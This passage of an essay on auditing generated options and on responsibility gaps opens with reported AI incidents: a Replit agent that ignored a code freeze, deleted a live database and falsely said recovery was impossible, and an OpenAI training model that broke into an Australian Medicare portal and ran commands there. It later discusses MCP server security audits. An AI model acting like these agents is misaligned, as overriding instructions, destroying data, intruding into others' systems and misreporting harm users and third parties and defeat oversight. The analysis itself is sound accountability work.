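The app, the database and the agent were all inside Replit, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a press report reproduced on a university blog. Lemkin hadn't connected an outside agent to his company's systems, so the agent's access seems to have come with the service. Somebody at Replit presumably decided to let the agent change databases, because it couldn't have built the app otherwise. The coverage doesn't establish whether anyone there decided to let it delete a customer's live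 data, or whether Lemkin could have switched that ability off.

Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), and SFist (2025) quotes a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". But these were instructions to the model, which could act against them, just as it can set "confirm=true" by itself. Lemkin also had some warning, as he recalled in a post quoted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* that he had started work that day in spite of Replit "constantly ignoring code freezes".

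The case partly fits the pattern of each side relying on the other. Lemkin trusted the agent to obey the freeze, and Replit evidently had nothing that enforced the freeze on the agent's commands. Afterwards, Replit's chief executive apologised and the company introduced a separation between databases. If the agent had been working on a separate copy, the live data would have been untouched even if it ignored every instruction.

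The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but this is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible confession whatever the cause. It also wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and Replit did recover the data.

### The Medicare portal

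The second incident had no user who could have answered a prompt. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, early on 19 June, Australian time.

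OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. According to the company's statement, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

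OpenAI had deliberately given the model internet access because the exercise was meant to teach it to find published statistics, but nobody had given it access to the portal's internal files. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepts that its models were not authorised to use the government sites as they did. Neither the statement quoted by Gibson nor the coverage of the parliamentary hearing that followed reveals who approved live internet access for a model without the usual safeguards, or whether that person considered what else the model could do with it. The model could break in because it had a general tool for using the web and somebody else's server had a flaw.

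Another site that OpenAI's models visited that month is closer to the other cases, in which nobody chose to offer the option. The New South Wales crime statistics bureau has a public crime map that gives every visitor's browser credentials for requesting data. A model used those credentials and received system settings and logs as well as statistics. Probably nobody at the bureau decided to offer its logs to the public, although the evidence for this is OpenAI's own description.

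Asking a person before each action would not have been practical at OpenAI. Its later review of past activity covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and staff could not have approved each call in even a small fraction of them. A fail-safe default would have kept the model off the live internet, or limited it to approved sites, unless somebody had decided that a task needed more access. OpenAI has since moved toward this by tightening network restrictions and limiting live access. It also added monitoring so that staff can stop training if a model misuses the internet, as Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported.

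At the October hearing, a questioner asked Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, whether one of its models could breach Australian water or gas facilities. Kwon replied that it would depend on the security controls of the company concerned. He also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The advice is sensible, and the portal did have a serious flaw. But Services Australia had no agreed protocol with OpenAI and didn't know that the experiment was taking place. The developers of an MCP server and an MCP host have at least adopted the same protocol, and each can read what the protocol recommends to the other.

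OpenAI's account of the breach also changed. On 10 September it told Services Australia by email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but 18 days later it said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things.

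## How can harmful options be found before someone uses them?

An approval prompt gives someone a last chance to stop a deletion. An organisation can also review its menus beforehand and remove the harmful entries. Reviewing a short menu just means reading it.

People can't reliably find harmful options in longer menus by reading every entry. One person would need nine working weeks to read the 650,000 rows of the Xandr file, and a live list would have changed by then. Harmful entries are also rare, so someone who has just read 5,000 dull labels may well be skimming when a harmful one comes up.

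User reports are of limited help in finding harmful options early. *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation*, a 2020 paper by Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues at Microsoft, calls these reports "invaluable", but they arrive only after someone has seen the suggestion, and they tend to cover the most glaring cases. An option that hardly anyone uses may never be reported, as Facebook found with its hateful ad audiences.

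### What a random sample can show

The alternative that takes the least work is to number the entries and read a random sample. If an auditor reads a fraction f of a list with k harmful entries, the chance of missing all of them is about (1 − f)ᵏ.

Suppose a list has 29,000 categories, roughly as many as ProPublica downloaded from Facebook in 2016, and 20 of them are harmful.

| Entries read | Harmful entries found, on average | Chance of finding none |
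|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 24% |
| 4,000 | 2.8 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 0.02% |

Sampling is a poor way to clean up a list. If 20 of 29,000 categories are harmful, an auditor who reads 1,000 at random has about a 50 percent chance of finding none of them. To have a 95 percent chance of finding all 20, the auditor would have to read all but about 75 categories.

Random sampling is much better for estimating how many harmful entries a list contains than for finding them. If a share p of the list is harmful, a random sample of n entries contains none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the upper limit on the harmful share, at 95 percent confidence, when the sample contains no harmful entries. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An auditor who reads 3,000 of 650,000 rows and finds nothing can rule out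 a share above 0.1 percent, but that still allows up to 650 harmful rows. To lower the limit to 20 rows, the auditor would have to read about 90,000 without finding any, which takes 50 hours at two seconds each.

Mahabal and colleagues checked 2,000 of the 1.7 million Pinterest queries that their software had classed as not being about drugs, and found no drug queries among them. By the same rule, the 1.7 million could still include up to about 2,600 drug queries, compared with the 15,670 that the software found.

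These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every harmful entry they read. If they notice only 80 percent, the limit in the earlier example rises from 650 rows to about 810. A company can measure this percentage by planting known harmful entries among the ones it gives to reviewers. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes an equivalent method for software, in which a company inserts security flaws to see how many its testers catch.

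Outsiders usually can't list all the entries, because a search box shows only about ten suggestions at a time. *Mining Search Engine Query Logs via Suggestion Sampling* (Bar-Yossef and Gurevich, 2008) describes a way to draw a random sample anyway. A program builds a query letter by letter, favouring letters that seem to lead to many suggestions, until it reaches a suggestion. Because this method reaches some suggestions more easily than others, the program gives the easier ones less weight in the results.

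Collecting 10,000 suggestions from one search engine took 5.7 million requests. At one request a second, a pace chosen to avoid being blocked, that would take 66 days. The method also can't find a suggestion that ranks below ten others whatever the user types.

### Getting software to read everything

A company that can export its whole list can have a language model classify every row. Suppose 650 of 650,000 rows are harmful, and the model flags 95 percent of them and 1 percent of the harmless rows. It would flag about 7,100 rows, of which about 620 would be harmful. A person could check the flagged rows in four hours. After that, the company would need to check only new and changed rows.

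The model would still miss about 30 harmful rows, and a second run would probably miss most of them too. The model would also have only the label, which would not have been enough to interpret Facebook's "NPD" category.

Some menus can't be exported as a complete list. A chatbot that writes new follow-up questions for each conversation can produce more of them than anyone could store, so a company can only test samples of its output. An agent's tools are much easier to review in full. An MCP server supplies its tool list on request, and a person can read 40 names and descriptions in one short sitting.

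### Starting from known examples

An auditor can find far more harmful entries in the same time by searching where they are likely to be. Slate did this when it typed "Kill Mus" into Facebook's advertising tool, and the Los Angeles Times did it when it tried the names of lesser-known Nazis. Inside a company, the search can start from user reports or from failures found by a red team, a group whose job is to look for them.

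Hazen and colleagues describe several ways to build on those first finds. Staff can turn them into templates such as "is [person] …", then read the most common ways people complete each one. Software can look for queries that lead people to click on the same pages as a known bad query, which may turn up the same idea in different words. It can also check where a suggestion leads, because an innocent phrase that brings up malware or pornography should not be suggested either.

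Finding nothing in a well-aimed search can be strong evidence that a list contains few harmful options. Kaur (2026) worked this out for safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and the same mathematics applies to lists. If a search finds something harmful in nine out of ten bad lists but only one in ten good ones, then finding nothing is nine times as likely with a good list as with a bad one. To get equally strong evidence from random checks that 0.05 percent of entries are harmful rather than 0.1 percent, an auditor would need to check about 4,400 entries and find them all harmless.

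Finding abusive suggestions after the name of a social group is weak evidence of how a search engine treats that group in particular if the same wording also brings up abuse for other subjects. In May 2019, Google's suggestions after "geese are" included "evil", "jerks" and "the worst", according to an example on the page for *suggests*, a program by the researcher Ronald Robertson.

The main weakness of directed search, such as Pinterest's hunt for drug queries, is that someone has to supply the starting point. Hazen and colleagues warn that searching near known examples is likely to miss different kinds of harm. Auditors who all come from one country can also miss harms that people elsewhere would recognize. In the United States, "black and tan" is a drink made with two beers, but in Ireland it recalls a brutal British force sent against the independence movement.

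### Following suggestions of suggestions

Robertson, Jiang and colleagues introduced a method in 2019 that needs fewer guesses about what might be harmful. They called it recursive algorithm interrogation: a program enters a search, records the suggestions, enters each of those as a new search, and so on. Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, used it to study what Google suggested about 55 leading German politicians:

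1. The program entered a politician's name and recorded up to ten suggestions.
2. It added each letter from a to z after the name, which could bring the total to 270.
3. It entered every suggestion as a new search and recorded what came up.
4. It repeated this to a depth of eight levels, or until there were no more suggestions.
5. The researchers cut off branches that had wandered away from the politician.

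The fifth step matters because a search can end up on a different subject. One suggestion for Volker Wissing, then the transport minister, was just "wissing", which is also the name of a town, and all the suggestions below it were about the town. The researchers dropped another politician, Gerd Müller, altogether because most of the suggestions seemed to be about the footballer of the same name.

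Over two days in February 2022, the program collected 21,407 suggestions. After the researchers removed the politicians' names, 8,899 different suggestions remained. Someone who looked only at the first list of suggestions for each name would have seen at most 550.

Haak and Schaer looked for bias between groups, not for single harmful entries. They found that women had a larger share of political suggestions than men, whereas earlier studies of the top suggestions had found the opposite. I would treat this cautiously, because gender explained only about 7 percent of the variation, the result was barely statistically significant, and the researchers also tested several other attributes. But the reversal suggests that the first ten suggestions can be a poor guide to the rest.

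A later project had a similar result. Bruns's conference notes, *Assessing Bias in Search Query Suggestions* (2025), describe a talk by Haak on about 47,000 different suggestions from Google and Bing for 352 American politicians. On both search engines, the biased suggestions tended to appear lower in the list.

Deeper suggestions also reach fewer people, so an auditor who counts every suggestion equally will exaggerate how often users see the bad ones. The method mostly finds suggestions related to its starting terms, so a crawl that begins with politicians' names will not show what the search box suggests to a lonely teenager.

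### Test accounts

Anonymous searches mostly bring up what is popular with everyone. To learn what a particular kind of user sees, investigators can create an account with that user's age and settings, as Global Witness did when it registered TikTok accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds. A careful test uses pairs of accounts that differ in only one respect, such as age, so that investigators can tell what caused any difference in the results.

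A test account can prove that a harmful suggestion reached an account of that kind, but finding none on a handful of accounts is only weak evidence that similar accounts are safe. If none of Global Witness's seven test accounts had received sexual suggestions, as many as 35 percent of similar accounts could still have received them, at 95 percent confidence. New accounts also lack the months of viewing that shape a real child's suggestions, and investigators who imitate that history have to guess at it.

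The results can also go out of date quickly. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021), which used suggestions from three search engines, warns that the same method might produce different results later because the companies keep changing their algorithms.

### Scanning code and running servers

The label on an agent's tool is only a claim about what the tool's code does. An auditor can check it by reading the code, or by running the server and watching what it does.

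*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that combines a static scan with a dynamic one. The static scan searches a server's code and tool descriptions for words and patterns associated with risky abilities, such as a Python command that starts another program. The dynamic scan runs the server in a sealed-off container, sends it hostile inputs, and records which files it opens, which commands it runs and which network connections it makes.

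The researchers tried both scans on nine servers that other developers had made vulnerable on purpose. The static scan flagged both Python servers and none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it couldn't analyse. The dynamic scan flagged all nine.

The scan flagged all nine servers in the test, but all nine were vulnerable, so a program that flagged everything would have scored just as well. Huang and colleagues give no rate of false alarms. Five of the JavaScript servers also received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name. The scan may have been reacting to something these servers had in common rather than to their individual flaws.

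In a larger test, the program flagged 367 of 491 samples of tools with malicious descriptions, or 75 percent. The researchers also claim 100 percent detection, but only for samples that contained an explicit sign of a risky ability. The extractor in the study of approval prompts, also a static scan, missed 83 percent of destructive tools.

A third approach is to contact servers that are already online. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) gathered addresses from 11 sources, including code repositories and MCP directories, and sent each one the opening message of an MCP session to see whether a server replied. Four rounds in July 2026 confirmed 640 servers, and Padilla tested 414 of them for security flaws. Across all 640, Padilla counted 687 tools that, judging by their names and descriptions, would let anyone run commands on the server's computer without logging in.

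Probing catches problems that arise only when someone puts a server online, such as a missing password, and that a scan of the code might miss. But it covers only a small share of MCP servers. An outside estimate in May 2026 put the number on the public internet at more than 21,000, and investigators can't reach servers that run on a user's own computer. A responsible investigator also can't call a stranger's deletion tool to see whether it works.

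The servers change quickly too. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6 percent) had disappeared three days later. Some may have been offline only briefly, since Padilla lists developers' laptops among the likely causes. Even so, a company that approves an outside server can't assume that the same server will still be there a few days later.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

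None of these searches shows how much it has missed, but two teams can estimate this by searching the same list separately and comparing what they find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one team finds 40 harmful entries, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40 percent. If it found 40 percent of all the harmful entries, its 40 finds imply a total of 100. In general,

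total ≈ (first team's finds × second team's finds) / finds in common

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different entries out of an estimated 100, so about 42 remain unseen. The estimate is rough when the overlap is this small. If the teams had found nine entries in common, the estimated total would be 133, and with 15 it would be 80.

The formula assumes that every entry is equally easy to find, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. But two teams may well search with the same list of slurs or the same language model. Suppose there are 100 harmful entries, 50 of which contain a word on a shared list. The first team finds 36 of those 50 and four of the others, while the second finds 27 and three. About 20 entries will be found by both teams, almost all of them containing a word on the list. The formula then gives a total of 60. Since the teams have found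 about 50 different entries between them, that would leave about ten to find, when about 50 actually remain.

Dividing up the work causes the opposite error. If one team searches for drugs and the other for racism, they will find few of the same suggestions, and the estimate will be too high. The teams also have to agree on when two findings count as the same. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives this as one reason the method doesn't work for software flaws found by automated testing. The other is that such tests are not independent. For suggestions, the teams would need a rule on whether a misspelled insult counts separately from the correctly spelled one.

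*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes a related estimate, based on counting the user reports that name a software defect nobody else has reported. If 14 of 200 reports about harmful suggestions each name a suggestion nobody else has reported, then about 7 percent of users' future encounters with harmful suggestions will involve one that the company doesn't know about.

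They describe this figure as an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true value only 53 percent of the time. It also requires a record of what users encountered, which will be incomplete because many people who see something vile will close the page without reporting it. Most importantly for generated options, it measures how often people run into unknown entries, not how many there are, so a hateful audience that one advertiser a year might use would barely affect it.

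### When the words alone are not enough

When a search box suggests "fraud" after a person's name, the suggestion may defame an honest accountant, warn people about a convicted swindler or point to a professor who studies fraud. The wording is the same in all three cases, so a list of forbidden words can't tell them apart. Hazen and colleagues discuss the harsher example of "serial killer" after a name, and conclude that a search engine should check a trusted source before showing such a suggestion.

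Harmless phrases can also look harmful. "Prince William trash" looks like an insult but probably refers to rubbish collection in Prince William County, Virginia. Mahabal and colleagues had trouble with phrases such as "its over", which could be about a football match or come from someone in despair.

Whether a suggestion is harmful sometimes depends on what the user has already typed. A suggestion about suicide is reasonable for someone who has typed most of the word, but Hazen and colleagues consider it a possible problem after "why do teens", which could be completed in many other ways. An auditor therefore needs to record the suggestion, the typed text and, where possible, the age on the account.

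Software can narrow down which options a person needs to check. It can search for accusations next to names and pass the results to someone who checks the facts. For subtler bias, Haak and Kreutz (2024), in *Investigating Bias in Political Search Query Suggestions by Relative Comparison with LLMs*, had language models compare suggestions two at a time, then turned the results into scores with a version of the Elo system used in chess. Comparing two suggestions is easier than judging one short phrase alone. But a ranking can't determine how biased a suggestion has to be before a company should remove it, so a person still has to set that threshold.

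### Checking combinations

Harmful combinations are even harder to find because there are so many to check. An agent with 50 tools has 1,225 possible pairs (50 × 49 / 2). At one minute per pair, checking them all takes about 20 hours, and each new tool adds at least 50 more pairs.

A quicker method is to label what each tool can do and then look for dangerous combinations of labels. Suppose 12 of the 50 tools can read confidential data and five others can send data outside the company. Then only 60 pairs can leak data directly, with one tool reading it and the other sending it, and the company could eliminate all of these pairs by removing the five tools that send data.

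This works only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and only if the labels are right. In the study of ClawHub skills, the labels were often wrong. Padilla's test program includes a check for chains of tools, but the study doesn't report how often such chains were dangerous.

Running an agent on realistic tasks in a sealed-off copy of the company's systems can reveal harmful combinations that no one listed. But the test covers only the paths the agent takes, so a run that finds no harm is even weaker evidence about rare combinations than a harmless sample is about rare entries.

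### Auditors inside and outside the company

A company's employees can export the whole list, read the generator's rules, see entries that always rank too low to appear, and remove a bad one before a user sees it. Outsiders see only the entries the company shows them, often a few at a time. Christl's discovery of the Xandr file on a public web page was a lucky exception.

For years, outsiders did much of the published auditing, usually after a system was already in use. In 2020 Deborah Raji and colleagues, several of them at Google, proposed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that companies should audit their own systems during development and keep documents from each stage. Internal auditors at Facebook might have asked what would happen when the company connected its profile fields to its advertising menu. Outsiders could raise that question only after Facebook was already offering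 "Jew hater" to advertisers as a category.

Access doesn't guarantee that employees will find the problem. Hazen and colleagues, who could use Bing's search logs, write that the number and variety of queries make discovery "extremely difficult" even for a search engine's developers. Employees may also share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the generator, and their employer has reasons not to publish what they find. Facebook's reviewers approved "white genocide conspiracy theory", and the objection came from reporters.

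Secrecy makes outside work harder, but search companies keep their filters private partly so that people who want to plant suggestions can't work around them. A company could get much of the benefit of outside scrutiny by giving independent auditors the full list under a confidentiality agreement. Using an internal team and an outside one would also make the two-team estimate more trustworthy, because they are less likely to share a word list.

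### What an audit can certify

If reviewers checked 3,000 randomly chosen rows of the 650,000-row list and found no violations of their rules, they could certify with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 650 rows in the whole list violated those rules. An honest certificate would include the date, the rules and the sample size. The limit would be higher if the reviewers missed some of the entries planted to test them. They could not certify that the list was safe, because their check would not cover harms outside the rules, harmful combinations of entries, or rows that the generator added later.

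A company may prefer to certify that it has improved, for instance by halving the number of harmful rows from 650 to 325. A clean sample is limited evidence of this, and a small one is very weak evidence. By Kaur's formula, a clean result from 3,000 rows is about 4.5 times as likely if the company has succeeded as if nothing has changed. With 520 rows, the size of a well-known set of safety tests for AI models, it is only 1.3 times as likely.

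A complete review of a fixed list supports a stronger statement, that someone looked at every entry and judged it acceptable. The reviewer may still have judged badly, and the review no longer applies once the generator runs again.

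## Is anyone to blame when nobody made the choice?

Even a good audit will miss some harmful entries. When one of them comes to light, people ask whose fault it is, and companies often answer that nobody chose it. Set out in full, that defence runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they chose it, or could and should have foreseen it.
2. Nobody chose this entry.
3. Nobody could have foreseen this entry.
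4. So nobody is to blame.

Philosophers call such a case a responsibility gap because someone seems to be responsible for the harm, but no person meets the usual conditions for blame. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes it as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under the leading theories and how much we intuitively think there is. This description leaves open whether the theories are too lenient or the intuitions are wrong.

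### Where the argument comes from

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands in government. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top, or by blaming everyone together. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each official had caused and whether they had acted willingly.

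The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. She counted it as one of four barriers to accountability, according to Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), who include Nissenbaum. Another is that developers dismiss harm by treating bugs as unavoidable. A third is that people blame the computer as if it could be at fault, the excuse ChannelX rejected for the T-shirts. The last is ownership without liability, in which companies own software but deny responsibility for what it does.

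These barriers make it hard to assign blame, but someone may still deserve it. If ten people contributed to a menu that includes a harmful option, one of them may well have been careless.

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that with some machines nobody is to blame. To be responsible, people must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. A manufacturer gives its customers that control by explaining what the machine will do. If someone burns down their house with a candle, it is their own fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias then imagines an office lift that learns from the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Because the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, the manufacturer could not have predicted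 the delay, and Matthias concludes that blaming the manufacturer would be unjust.

This argument covers only some generated options. Matthias contrasts learning machines with ordinary programs, in which a programmer has written every line and any error is the programmer's own. Fowler's T-shirt script was an ordinary program, and so is a generator that turns an API description into tools, so the argument doesn't clear the programmer of blame in either case. It fits autocomplete better, because users' searches keep changing the suggestions.

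Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies could produce harms without a culpable person long before machines could learn. They divide the problem into four gaps:

- A culpability gap arises when everyone involved has a good excuse, because none of them could have predicted or prevented the harm.
- A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their actions to one another, like a doctor who relies on software for a diagnosis and can't give the patient the reasons.
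- A public accountability gap arises when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software.
- An active responsibility gap arises when designers, managers or users don't realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

Only the culpability gap concerns blame. Even if the argument for that gap succeeds and no one is to blame, people may still owe an explanation or have a duty to prevent the next harm.

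### Blame without a choice

People are often to blame for harm they did not choose. A landlord who never has the boiler serviced doesn't choose to poison the tenants, but he is negligent by omission, meaning that he failed to take the care the situation called for. The opening line of the argument allows for this with the words "could and should have foreseen", so a company can't escape blame just by showing that nobody chose the entry.

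Some philosophers doubt that people deserve blame for thoughtlessness, since nobody can decide to attend to a risk they have never thought of. But often the person knew enough earlier to ask what could go wrong. Fowler may never have thought of the word "rape", but he must have known that he was selling slogans he hadn't read.

Deciding how much care is enough is harder. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for harm caused by AI if its makers kept the risk as low as technology allows and distributed it fairly.

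Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are tolerable, but object that engineers would end up setting their own standard. They note that courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions, partly because a profession's view of reasonable care can reflect its own interests. Similarly, if no online shop reads its generated slogans, that makes the practice normal in the trade but doesn't show that it is reasonable, especially when Fowler's 700 words would have taken minutes to read.

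The claim that nobody chose the entry needs checking too. Facebook itself said that human reviewers had approved its "white genocide conspiracy theory" category. If no record survives, outsiders have only the company's word that nobody chose an entry, and the company has an interest in saying so.

### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Anyone who has run a website with an empty text box knows that some people will type abuse into it. Facebook could therefore have foreseen that some users would enter abuse as their field of study, even though nobody there could have predicted the particular entry "How to burn jews".

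With a long enough list, harmful entries become close to certain. Suppose one generated slogan in 10,000 is vile. The chance that a list of 11,200 slogans contains at least one is

1 − 0.9999¹¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 67 percent

This assumes that each slogan is vile or harmless independently of the rest. If one bad word spoiled every slogan made from it, so that vile slogans came only in groups of 16, the chance at the same average rate would be only about 7 percent. But at that rate, 3 million terms, the number that Facebook withdrew, would include about 300 vile ones. Even if those came in groups of 16, a list that long would almost certainly contain some. Anyone who starts a generator on that scale therefore has good reason to expect vile results, even without knowing what they will be.

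In a footnote, Matthias argues that statistical knowledge of this sort doesn't help settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't rule out errors. That seems hasty, because to be responsible for a harm, people need to know only enough to take a precaution against it. A bottling company that knows one bottle in 10,000 will burst can't tell which one, but we would still blame it for skipping the pressure test.

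This reply can apply too widely, since anything is foreseeable if the description is vague enough. The description has to be specific enough to suggest what to do. "Users will type abuse into this box" is specific enough, because the obvious response is to check the text before selling it. "Customers may find a dangerous use for two harmless products" would have been borderline before the first such case, because it gives a shop little idea of which pairs to check.

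Harms are also easier to foresee once they have happened. TikTok could perhaps have claimed to be surprised when Global Witness first reported sexualised search suggestions in April 2025, but it could hardly do so when the researchers found them again in July.

### Tracing the harm to an earlier decision

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we still blame them because they chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this tracing. A person who lacked control or knowledge at the moment of harm can still be to blame for an earlier decision that led to it. With generated options, that decision is usually to run the generator and publish whatever comes out. The argument for a responsibility gap concerns only the entry, so it doesn't rule out blame for this decision.

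John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* explains why Matthias thought learning machines make it harder to trace a fault back to someone. We normally trace it to the designers because they set the limits within which the machine operates, but a machine that learns may move beyond those limits. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that releasing an unpredictable machine can itself be the fault. If the manager of a car company puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, the manager "could and should have known better". They are less sure about blaming developers, who have less say over whether to release a product.

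Matthias partly concedes this point. He writes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts at all if it failed to warn buyers of the dangers, although there may have been no safer system to sell. Many generated menus plainly had a safer alternative. Facebook, for example, switched to a checked list of about 5,000 terms within two weeks of ProPublica's report and kept selling advertisements.

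If we can trace blame back to earlier contributors, though, it is not obvious where to stop. Fowler's script needed a dictionary that somebody had compiled. An agent's delete tool depends on the programmers who wrote the operation, the person who wrote the generator, the administrator who ran it and the people who designed MCP. Tracing blame this way could make all of them answerable for any harm that results.

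Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), accepts much of this but argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. His main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and walk away, and he owes the parents an answer if they ask what happened. Kiener's rule is that people must answer for a harm if they caused or helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm.

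Both conditions matter. Dictionary compilers have no duty to guard against offensive shirts, so they aren't answerable for Fowler's slogans, even though he couldn't have made them without a word list. Drivers do have a duty to avoid hitting people, and a company that publishes a menu surely has some duty to its readers. The designers of MCP are a harder case. Their specification recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call, so they evidently saw the danger, but they don't control the applications that ignore this advice.

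Several people can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in denying that responsibility is like a pie, where more guests mean smaller slices. On this view, nobody can use the involvement of others as an excuse. Kiener acknowledges that this creates a practical problem, because a victim who can demand an answer from 50 people may get 50 brief apologies and no explanation.

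### Can a company be to blame?

Another way to resist the argument is to say that an organisation may have made the choice even if no individual did. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that an organisation can be an agent in its own right, with views and decisions that don't simply match those of its members. This can happen through voting. Suppose three managers must decide whether to publish search suggestions that nobody has reviewed. They agree to publish only if the filter is reliable and user reports will catch whatever it misses.

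| | Is the filter reliable? | Will reports catch the rest? | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on each question separately, the majority answers yes to both and the company publishes, although two of the three, B and C, think it shouldn't. The decision is the company's in a way that it isn't B's or C's.

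Pettit concluded that a group can be responsible for an outcome even when none of its members is. He called this the "problem of no hands". Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think such conclusions are drawn too quickly. The example supports their caution, because B and C agreed to the voting procedure and could have objected when they saw where it led.

A more common objection to blaming companies is that they have no feelings to hurt, and that shareholders and junior staff bear any penalty. That is partly true. But a company can understand a complaint, admit fault and change its rules, which is most of what we want from someone we blame. Blaming the company also needn't excuse its managers, since, as Kiener argues, blaming one party doesn't reduce the blame another deserves.

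Corporate blame works only where there is an organisation to blame, and many generated options arise from interactions between different organisations' products. For example, the developer of an MCP server and the developer of a host may never have heard of each other. They are not a group that could deliberate, apologise or change its behaviour.

### Who answers for a search suggestion?

In *Responsible epistemic technologies* (2017), Boaz Miller and Isaac Record rule out everyone else before assigning responsibility to the company. In one of their examples, American parents were two and a half times as likely to ask Google whether a son was gifted as whether a daughter was, and twice as likely to ask whether a daughter was overweight as whether a son was. Yet girls were more likely to be in programmes for gifted children, and boys were more likely to be overweight. A search box that learns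 its suggestions from these parents may cause someone to worry about a daughter's weight who never had before.

Miller and Record argue that the parents can't be responsible as a group, because they aren't organised and have nothing in common except a search. People who work together to plant a suggestion are an exception. It is also unfair to blame each parent individually, because a parent may have had a good reason to search, doesn't know how one search affects others, and has almost no influence on the result. The algorithm can't be responsible either, because it can't judge which suggestions are harmful in context.

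The remaining candidate for blame is the search company. Miller and Record accept that the involvement of many hands may excuse a single programmer who wrote one part of a large system, but they see no reason for it to excuse the company that controls the whole system. They treat a company's blacklist as a tacit admission that some suggestions are wrong and that it can remove them. They want search companies to remove suggestions that come from organised attacks, spread damaging stereotypes about disadvantaged groups, or link named people with bad conduct.

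Ruling out the alternatives doesn't by itself show that the company is responsible, since someone who believes in a responsibility gap would rule out the company too. Miller and Record's better argument is that only the company can change how the suggestions work, and that once a precaution becomes feasible, taking it tends to become a duty. They expect the company to watch for patterns of harmful suggestions and act on them, not to prevent every one.

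Their argument is stronger now than in 2017, when they thought that software faced "insurmountable difficulties" in judging context. Language models are now much better at it, and a company can have one read its entire list, so more precautions are practicable. Users seem to agree about who has the duty. Information Matters' *Users Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026) describes an interview study in which participants largely held platforms responsible for inappropriate suggestions, though they found it difficult to say where the line should be.

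### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite mistake is to blame whoever was closest to the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. But a human operator who serves as a moral crumple zone takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

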